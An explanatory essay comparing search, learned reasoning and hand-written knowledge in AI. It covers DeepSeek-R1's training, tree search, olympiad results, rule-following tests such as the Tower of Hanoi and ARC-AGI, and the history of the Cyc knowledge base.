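### How DeepSeek's model learned to backtrack

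DeepSeek tried both an outside search program and learned reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to copy AlphaGo's method. DeepSeek's researchers had a model divide its answers into steps, which served as the moves in a tree. A second network, the value model, scored unfinished answers and guided Monte Carlo tree search to complete ones. The researchers trained both networks on the results and planned to repeat the process until both were strong.

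The search stopped working well as the team scaled it up. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible two-token continuations. The team therefore limited the number of branches at each point, which could leave the search stuck with mediocre answers. The value model was also hard to train, because judging half a proof is much harder than determining who won a game of Go, and its mistakes affected every step of the search.

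The team says these failures don't prove the approach can't work. Tree search could still improve a model's answers when a good value model already existed, but the researchers couldn't reproduce AlphaGo's cycle, in which the network and the search improve each other.

They had more success with a simpler kind of reinforcement learning. At each training step, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 complete answers to each of 32 questions, and a program checked the results. The reward for an answer was then compared with the average for the same question:

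advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. This training doesn't need a search tree or a value model.

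This training produced the sharp rise in the model's score on a hard school mathematics contest. The revised version of the paper reports a final score of 77.9 percent, where the original reported 71. This stage included no worked examples of backtracking, but an answer that starts again after a mistake is more likely to end correctly and earn the reward.

In one answer, the model began rearranging an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and started over. The researchers counted ten words that often accompany this behaviour, including "mistake", "check" and "retry", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" hardly appeared before step 4,000 and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

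Word counts are a rough measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. The researchers also doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, which may explain part of the late increase. The model may have learned backtracking from its pretraining data rather than discovering it by itself, since that data included many mathematical texts and, by accident, web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

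To check for such copying, the team applied similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After this training, the model scored 22.3 percent on the same contest, compared with 7.9 percent for its standard version. So a model can improve in this way without training on a reasoning model's output, though it could still have learned from human writing how to correct mistakes. As in the parity experiment, reinforcement learning probably strengthened something that pretraining had already made possible.

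Scale mattered too. The team first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which gave repetitive answers and improved little. The method began to work well with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

### Trees, repeated attempts and longer reasoning

Almost any method improves with more computation, so whether a chain of thought with backtracking works better than a separate search program depends partly on how much computation each one uses. According to *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026), tree search is more accurate than picking the best of several answers, but it also uses more computation. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) calls for a standard way to report computation so that such results can be compared.

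Backtracking should help when a model can locate its mistakes. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds only once in 1,024 tries. If the model can recognise a bad step immediately and retry it, it needs about 20 steps in total. If it can't tell which step was wrong, it has to start over and gains almost nothing. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) proves more generally that reflecting on earlier attempts reduces the number needed from exponential to polynomial under some conditions but not others.

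Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared searching in one long chain with making many short attempts, given equal computation. In one task, CountDown, a player combines four numbers to reach a target, for example (7 − 4) × (6 + 2) = 24. The researchers trained one small transformer to search in a long chain, using complete records of a program's search, including the dead ends. They trained another on correct solutions only. It made many short attempts, and a program checked whether any was right.

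The model that made short attempts did better at CountDown, while the backtracking model, which wrote one long chain, did better at hard Sudoku puzzles. In CountDown, the backtracking model had learned an inefficient way of searching from the program that wrote its examples. It did about as well as the other model once the researchers left out some of the written steps, so that it had to do more of the work internally. Backtracking is probably more useful in Sudoku because one early mistake can ruin the whole grid.

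Reinforcement learning, however, greatly improved the backtracking model, which found better strategies than the ones it had copied. The other model became more accurate on its first attempt but benefited less from making many attempts. This helps explain why DeepSeek's approach worked, although these transformers had at most 38 million parameters and solved only puzzles.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested an actual search tree on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The tests used a language model with 7 billion parameters and another network that scored each step of its reasoning. The beam search in the table keeps only the few highest-scoring unfinished solutions at each step.

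| Method | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Most common of 8 answers | 71.4 |
| Highest-scoring of 8 answers | 72.7 |
| Beam search | 71.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| At least one of 8 answers correct | 79.8 |

Tree search did no better than picking the highest-scoring of eight separate answers, even though it generated many more tokens. The last row shows that the model often generated a correct answer that the scoring network did not pick out. The scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search uses early scores to decide where to continue, so their lower reliability supports DeepSeek's explanation of its own failure. The result comes from one language model and one scoring network, and a better scoring network could change it.

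Other researchers have had more success with tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search during reinforcement learning to find solutions that ordinary sampling misses. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62.95 percent on a group of mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time, and used 5.7 times less GPU time than simply training for longer. In *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026), older models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters beat a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model on a specialised task by searching over reasoning steps. These results show that a well-designed search can reduce training time or make up for a smaller model, but neither paper tests whether search still helps the largest reasoning models.

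Longer reasoning has advantages that repeated sampling lacks. On contest problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 percent, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7 percent. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score. The two models differ in much more than the length of their answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

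Longer reasoning also stops helping at some point. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1's answers were nearly five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, with similar accuracy. Reasoning models often continue after they have found the answer. They can also get stuck on a wrong approach, and starting again then helps. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8 percent of the school contest's problems with single answers and 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Long reasoning and repeated sampling therefore work well together.

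### Two years at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a way to compare explicit search with written reasoning. In July 2024, Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language of Lean, a proof checker. A network suggests the next line of a proof, Lean applies it and returns what remains to be proved, and a search program based on AlphaZero chooses which unfinished proof to continue. Because Lean rejects any invalid step, the search has exact rules to work with, which a search over ordinary text lacks.

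AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaGeometry2 solved a fourth. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a general language model had solved five of that year's six problems by writing proofs in English.

| | 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 | 2025: OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 points, one short of gold | 35 of 42 points each, a gold medal |
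| Problem statements | Formal versions that people wrote by hand | The original wording |
| Time | From minutes to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Checking of proofs | Lean and AlphaGeometry2's symbolic engine | Human graders |

The 2025 models did better with less help and less time, which is strong evidence that olympiad mathematics doesn't require formal search. It is much weaker evidence that written reasoning is the better method, because the newer models also benefited from another year of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and AlphaProof's network was comparatively small, with about 3 billion parameters.

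The problems also differed between the two years. The two that AlphaProof failed to solve in 2024 were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, which is often awkward to write in Lean. It did solve the hardest problem of 2024, which only five human contestants solved. Both 2025 models failed to solve the hardest problem of 2025, which was also in combinatorics.

The 2025 models may also have used search. Google DeepMind said that Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers, and OpenAI has not published how its model divided up its computation. Besides searching, AlphaProof generated many variations of the hardest problems and continued its reinforcement learning on them during the contest. To isolate the effect of formal search, researchers would have to test the same underlying model on the same problems, with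 the same amount of computation, both with and without Lean and the search tree.

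## Whether neural networks can apply rules exactly to new cases

Lean applies a rule of logic the same way however long the proof is. Sorting is a simpler example of exact rule-following. To put a list of numbers in order, a program can go through the list from left to right, swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeat this until no swaps are needed. The same instructions work for a list of any length.

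A network trained on lists of up to ten numbers may sort every such list correctly with a method that fails on longer lists. Suppose it uses attention to pick out the next number, giving the right position a score of 4 and every other position 0. In a list of ten, the right position gets 86 percent of the attention weight. In a list of 1,000 it gets 5 percent, so the output is mostly a blend of wrong numbers. Petar Veličković and colleagues proved in *Softmax Is Not Enough* (2024) that attention must spread out in this way as lists grow, if the scores stay within fixed limits.

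Systems with explicit rules have sometimes handled new cases better than purely neural networks. Marra and colleagues cite a hybrid system that learned addition from short numbers and outperformed purely neural networks on longer ones. But that comparison involved small systems, and most of the debate has been about large language models.

### Changing the names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether language models that can solve a school arithmetic problem can still solve it when the names and numbers change. They turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark into templates and made 50 new versions of each. The accuracy of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 87 percent on the original problems to an average of 79.1 percent on the new ones. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, from 95 to 94.9 percent.

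Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. On problems like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1 percent and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 77.4 percent.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because a model that is right 87 percent of the time will often score anywhere from 80 to 94 on 100 questions by chance. Desi Ivanova and colleagues found in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that few of the individual drops were statistically significant and that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. The drops caused by irrelevant remarks are too large to be explained by chance or harder arithmetic.

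Recent scores on GSM-Symbolic are scarce because leading developers have mostly moved on to harder tests. Mohsenvand's multiplication test from October 2026 is a reasonable substitute for the part of GSM-Symbolic that changes the numbers in a problem, and all three models tested got every product right. It doesn't show whether they would ignore irrelevant details, such as the small kiwis.

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the words more drastically. Many of its problems require a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. In a disguised version, "pick up" becomes "attack" and the other terms change too, but the rules stay the same. The change doesn't affect a planning program, because it doesn't use the words' meanings. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and less than 5 percent of the disguised ones.

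Reasoning models did much better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the same group reported that o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. On ordinary problems that needed 20 to 40 moves, it solved only about 24 percent. It cost 42 cents per problem, while a conventional planning program solved every problem in about a quarter of a second on average.

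A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave newer models harder problems from a planning competition. Their paper, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA, a strong planning program. Disguising the words in the problems still lowered the score of every model they tested, but by less than in earlier studies.

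### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. The rule is short. The player moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it.

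*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Non-reasoning models did as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles and worse on medium ones, and both kinds failed on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually solved the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks but almost never with ten. Including the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

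Many sceptics took this as proof that the models did not really reason. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with Claude Opus as co-author, made two main objections. The first was that some models had stopped because the list of moves was too long, and their output included this reason. The second concerned another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three. The researchers had counted cases with six or more pairs as failures, although those cases have no solution. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained mistakes.

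The objection about the river is correct. The one about length is only partly right. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes some 80,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. But the solution for ten disks takes only about 10,000, so the limit doesn't explain why models failed there. Models also failed on river puzzles with three pairs, which take just 11 moves.

When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, models could write it. They had the rule right but had trouble carrying it out hundreds of times in a row. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, a small chance of error at each move is enough to make accuracy collapse suddenly, as the table shows.

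| Chance that each move is right | 7 disks (127 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 88% | 36% | almost 0 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | almost 0 |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 35% |

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. An outside program asked for one move at a time, giving the model only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a model is wrong 1 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote among just three answers is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

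This success counts toward the wide reading of "scale suffices", since ordinary software divided up the work and counted the votes. Models have also improved at long procedures on their own. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. GPT-5 could carry out over 1,000 steps in a single answer, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed about 430. In their study, models without reasoning training made more mistakes once their context contained their earlier ones, so mistakes are not always independent. The models Mohsenvand tested in 2026 still failed some 300-digit and 1,000-digit sums, which require hundreds of carries.

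### Learning to recombine

The Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can apply a known rule repeatedly, whereas the older argument about variables was more about combining known parts in new ways. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions. The networks learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", but they were right only about 1 percent of the time on new commands such as "jump twice".

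Five years later, the same two researchers published *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023). They taught 25 people a tiny artificial language from 14 examples. "Lug" meant a blue circle and "wif" a green one. "Fep" tripled the word before it, so "lug fep" meant three blue circles. "Kiki" reversed the order of the words around it, so "lug kiki wif" meant a green circle, then a blue one. The participants then interpreted new combinations and got 80.7 percent exactly right.

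Lake and Baroni trained a small standard transformer, with 1.4 million parameters, on a long series of such languages. The words had different meanings in each one, so the network had to work out the meanings from the examples it was shown and combine them. On the language that people had learned, it answered correctly about 82 percent of the time and made similar kinds of mistakes to theirs, such as translating word by word and ignoring what "kiki" did to the order.

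This result refutes the claim that a standard network can't recombine parts as people do, since nobody added variables or rules to the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument now applies only to training, because the network gained the ability from training on many languages but not from ordinary training on one. Pretraining on the web may have a similar, though much less direct, effect because it also exposes a model to countless words used in unfamiliar ways.

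The network got every answer wrong on a version of the 2018 test that required longer outputs than any in training. It had learned to recombine parts, but only within the range of lengths it was trained on.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

François Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 because he thought existing benchmarks measured skill rather than intelligence. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a program can become good at almost any fixed task, such as chess, without being good at learning. So every ARC puzzle has its own rule, and a solver gets only a few examples of it. The rules use ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and whether two shapes are the same. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) explains that ARC is difficult for symbolic programs because nobody can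 write the rules in advance, and for neural networks because they usually need far more examples.

A grid counts as correct only if every cell is right. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest, says that two people who took version 1 scored 97 and 98 percent. Most puzzles in version 2, from 2025, combine two or more rules, and the set leaves out puzzles that a program could solve by trying every possibility. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people.

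The table tracks scores on hidden puzzles. The scores for Greenblatt's system come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, those for late 2025 from ARC Prize (2025), and the GPT-6.2 score from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Date | System | Score (percent) | Cost per puzzle | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | First contest winner | About 20 | – | Search over hand-written grid operations |
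| 1 | June 2024 | Ryan Greenblatt's system | 43 | About $400 | GPT-4o writes thousands of programs, which a computer tests |
| 1 | November 2024 | The ARChitects | 53.5 | – | A language model that trains further on each puzzle's examples |
| 2 | November 2025 | NVARC | 24 | $0.20 | Artificial training puzzles and further training on each new one |
| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | $2.20 | Chain of thought |
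| 2 | December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | About $30 | A loop in which the model tests and revises its answers |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | – | Chain of thought |
| 2 | December 2026 | Fields Model | 91.25 | – | An offline system within contest limits |

*ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, credits the jump in scores in 2024 to systems that adapt while they work on a puzzle, by searching or adjusting their parameters. A preview of OpenAI's o3 then reached 75.7 percent on version 1, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. Pretraining alone achieved very little. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model without reasoning training, got about 10 percent on version 1 and 1 percent on version 2.

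The contest forbids internet access and limits computing power, so entrants can't use the largest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams still passed 85 percent on version 2 in the latest round. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

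*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard, which despite its name also uses hidden puzzles. The entry runs a compressed version of an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model each write a program for the puzzle and test it on the examples, and another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The whole run takes up to 12 hours on four graphics processors, or about 12 minutes of one processor's time for each of the 240 puzzles. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices, not any single idea.

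Practice can still give a model some advantage when the test puzzles are hidden. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, and Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning, though the prompt had not mentioned colours or ARC. ARC Prize concludes that puzzles of this kind must be well represented in its training data. The hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough for such practice to help, but nobody has measured how much.

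### Games without instructions

Version 3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a player who sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but is not told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The score compares the number of actions a system uses on each level with the number people needed on their first try, so a system that wins by trying everything scores badly. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

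When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best verified score on its hidden games was 0.51 percent. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 percent in early July, and ARC Prize lists a score of 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent with the test's standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software that suited OpenAI's models better, it scored 99.9 percent.

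The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The table combines figures from Faisal and ARC Prize.

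| Model | Standard harness (percent) | Provider adapter (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The low scores in the first column therefore reflect lost working notes more than an inability to discover rules, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

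GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. Its 99.9 percent run, at a lower reasoning setting, cost about $19,000 for dozens of games, whereas ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted. On the standard harness, a run at the low setting cost $38,000 and scored 17.5 percent, while a run at the highest setting cost $26,000, presumably because a model that has worked out a game's rules wastes fewer moves.

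Astra's notes were unusually precise. In one game it recorded a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a shorthand it had made up for that game. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, though he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. The notes support his long-held view that such models are useful, but the network wrote them itself, as believers in scale had predicted.

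Tufa Labs, which won the offline contest on version 3 with a score of 72.56 percent, lets a language model write code as it plays. The team found that adding hand-crafted tools to its mid-2026 entry made the results worse, according to ARC Prize, and credited its gains to better base models and the ability to see images.

### A program search without a neural network

AlexNot, which Case and Danger built, uses no neural network. It looks for a short program that turns each example's input grid into its output grid. Suppose a puzzle has three examples, each with an output of 10 by 10 cells. A program could reproduce the outputs by storing all 300 colours, or it could reflect each input grid left to right. Both programs fit the examples perfectly, but the second is far shorter, and only it gives an answer for a new grid. AlexNot scores programs on their errors and their length. It repeatedly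 alters promising programs and keeps the better ones, using hand-written pattern detectors to propose changes.

On version 2's public set, AlexNot scored 13.33 percent. It ran for 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor, which cost $0.000035, while NVARC cost $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much. Case and Danger compare AlexNot's score with that of the third-placed entry of 2025, which was 12.64 percent. They then combined AlexNot with NVARC's neural system, and the pair scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. A version of AlexNot also recovered known equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business, so the method isn't limited to coloured grids.

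ARC Prize doesn't verify public-set scores, so they are best read as evidence that a method works at all, not as a ranking. Anyone can study the public puzzles, and people who write a program's operations and detectors may unintentionally fit them to those puzzles. The set has only 120 puzzles, so 13.33 percent is 16 correct answers, and chance alone could easily move that to 10 or 22. Public sets can also be easier than hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on version 3's public games but 7.78 percent on the hidden ones.

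The combined score is more informative because it comes from hidden puzzles. The gain is smaller than it seems next to NVARC's 24 percent, because that score came from the private set, and Nvidia reported 27.64 percent for NVARC on the public leaderboard. If the leaderboard used the same puzzles in both years, AlexNot added about four points. Even that gain means the program search solved some puzzles that the network missed.

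Small networks trained without web text are a fairer comparison for a purely symbolic program than GPT-6.2 is. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer that learned only from ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and scored 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a larger one, with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69 percent on the 2026 leaderboard. So a purely symbolic program can infer new rules very cheaply, and people can read exactly what it inferred, but it is far from the best at finding them. Case and Danger themselves don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

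### Errors of principle and errors of reliability

If a network has learned a rule but sometimes misapplies it, repeated attempts, smaller steps and checking should remove most of its errors. If it hasn't learned the rule, asking it again won't help. Errors on the Tower of Hanoi seem to be occasional misapplications, because a weak model completed a million moves when each one was decided by vote. Lake and Baroni's network seems not to have learned the rule it needed for the longer outputs on which it always failed.

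The disguised planning problems are harder to interpret. A system that follows the rules exactly should do equally well whatever words are used, so the lower scores show that models rely partly on meaning. People do too, as a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason shows. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, and usually no more than about one person in ten gets it. When Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the rule in 1982 to "if a person is drinking beer, they must be over 19", which has the same logic, nearly three-quarters chose the right cards. Sensitivity to wording therefore can't show that a system lacks general intelligence, unless people lack it too.

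People also make mistakes when applying rules, even in puzzles described as "easy for humans." In *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people on version 1 of ARC. The average participant solved 76 percent of the training puzzles and 64 percent of the harder evaluation puzzles, with three attempts at each. Raymond Panko's reviews of spreadsheet research find mistakes in a few percent of the formulas people write. Few people would complete 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi on paper without a mistake.

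By that standard, the leading models of late 2026 match or exceed people on most of these tests, and their remaining errors on long calculations look mainly like errors of reliability. These errors still matter more than a person's slips might, because a person who loses track often notices and starts again, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong sums looked just like its right ones. Models may also fail systematically in ways these tests don't cover, in which case a majority vote would confirm the mistake.

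ARC-AGI-3 is a demanding test of how systems handle unfamiliar rules, but its games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and a definite way to win. For that reason, ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. It is developing a fourth version, due in early 2027, that will require systems to come up with new ideas, which is harder to score than finding a hidden rule.

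## Whether common sense can be learned from data or must be written down

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game are few and fixed, so a player can discover them all by experiment. Common sense is much larger and vaguer. It includes knowing that nobody can throw an apple into space and that two people who sat next to each other at work probably know each other. Lenat thought people had to write down a substantial part of it before a machine could learn the rest. Believers in scale expect a network to learn it from text and video. Both approaches have now been tried for long enough to compare their results.

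### Cyc's forecasts and what happened

In Cyc's founding paper of 1985, Lenat and his colleagues planned to build its knowledge base over the next decade. Yuxi Liu, who reconstructed the project's history from papers, talks and archived web pages, collected many of the later forecasts.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Cyc knows enough by 1995 to start learning by reading | People still checked every statement by hand in 2023 |
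| About 1990 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | A small number of organisations used it |
| 2001 | 100 million statements by 2007 | About 30 million by 2022 |
| 2001 | By 2011, Cyc has learned everything that humanity knows | It had not begun to learn on its own |

Lenat was more candid in 1995 than these forecasts suggest, writing that he had started Cyc because he saw no alternative, though he knew it had little chance of success. But he also thought Cyc was close to being able to learn from text, and he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of the "doneness of Cyc" and said most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge, such as finance or oncology.

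By Liu's count, Cyc took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million statements. By Lenat's own figures, about 100 person-years had produced a million statements by 1995, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 1,900 person-years produced about 29 million, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. The rate rose by about half, whereas Lenat had expected growth to speed up sharply once Cyc could read. Liu finds that the cost per statement fell from about $5 to $0.70 after 2015, but suspects that the later work was easier because a company's business rules are often already written down.

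Lenat pointed out that the number of statements is a poor measure of what Cyc knows, because one general rule can replace a million specific ones. Cyc's failure to learn by reading is more damaging. Lenat held that understanding English requires common sense, so Cyc should have understood English better as its knowledge grew. Yet in 2006, after two decades of work, a system that used Cyc to check its translations from English into logic got only about half of the sentences right. By 2023, Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models would do the translating. These models were trained on a great deal of text and had no hand-written knowledge base, yet they understood English better than Cyc, which had the largest one.

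### What people used Cyc for

The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to help doctors find patients for medical studies. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation that drains fluid from around the heart. Cyc suggested pieces of a logical query, the doctor chose the ones that matched the question, and Cyc returned the patients with the reasons they were selected. Lenat said in a 2019 talk that the project had required 120,000 new statements, but that 95 percent of the statements Cyc used to answer the questions were already in its knowledge base. This is probably the best evidence that a large store of general knowledge can be reused. It doesn't show that Cyc could read ordinary English, because the doctor had to choose between its interpretations.

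Financial firms worked with Cyc to look for insider trading. In one case, according to MIT Technology Review, the system inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed that they had sat next to each other several years earlier. Few people would include that rule in a database of trades.

American military and intelligence agencies provided about half of Cyc's funding in its first two decades. One product, which ran from 2004 to 2008, was a database of over 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks. According to a 2003 press report, Cyc identified anthrax sent through the mail as a possible terrorist attack six months before it happened. Cyc also generated an implausible scenario in which 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives attacked the Hoover Dam, which is in a desert.

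Nobody outside the company can say how typical either suggestion was. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, explains why the system is hard to test. It has no specific task, such as translation, on which a tester could score it. Nearly all its statements are presumably true, because people wrote them. The important question is therefore how much is missing, but nobody has a list of everything common sense includes. An outsider would also need a lot of help from the company to use the system.

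Davis, a computer scientist who has spent much of his career on common-sense reasoning, reported that most AI researchers, including many who work on representing knowledge, regarded Cyc as a very elaborate failure. When they needed facts about the world, they used Wikipedia or WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English words. Cyc's developers had published very few examples of its reasoning, and most of these combined simple facts about categories. Davis asked them to publish one task, which they could design themselves, on which Cyc clearly did well. Nine years later, Liu found no scores for Cyc on public tests, and the company behind Cyc did not reply when he asked for some.

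### The defence of Cyc

Marcus has made the most sympathetic case for Cyc. In a tribute after Lenat's death in 2023, he called it a groundbreaking experiment that never fully came together, neither a success nor a failure. He pointed out that Cycorp, the company Lenat founded, was still in business after decades, while Babylon Health, a medical AI firm once worth about $2 billion, had just gone bankrupt ten years after it was founded. Davis also thinks that Cycorp's customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they kept paying. The company now offers products for running hospitals and managing supply chains.

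Cyc also influenced work elsewhere. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it early on and later joined Google, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc, including its ways of representing context and organising hierarchies, have affected most people's lives. Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, told Marcus that his group had used Cyc's representations for decades. He thinks modern industrial knowledge bases hold far more facts, but Cyc can represent a wider range of thoughts.

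Evidence may also be lacking because much of Cyc's best work is secret, since Cyc is commercial software and its clients included intelligence agencies. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that researchers may have ignored Cyc because it was closed to them. If so, their neglect is weak evidence of how well it worked.

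These are good reasons not to call Cyc worthless, but they give little support to Lenat's larger claim. Customers may have paid for a well-made expert system, and Liu argues that every known use could have been built with standard expert-system methods. Former employees wrote in an online discussion, which Liu treats as unverified, that hand-built algorithms handled much of what Lenat attributed to general reasoning. Secrecy can explain why a bank's results are missing, but not why there is no score on a public test. A good score would have been excellent advertising, so the lack of one after 40 years counts somewhat against Cyc.

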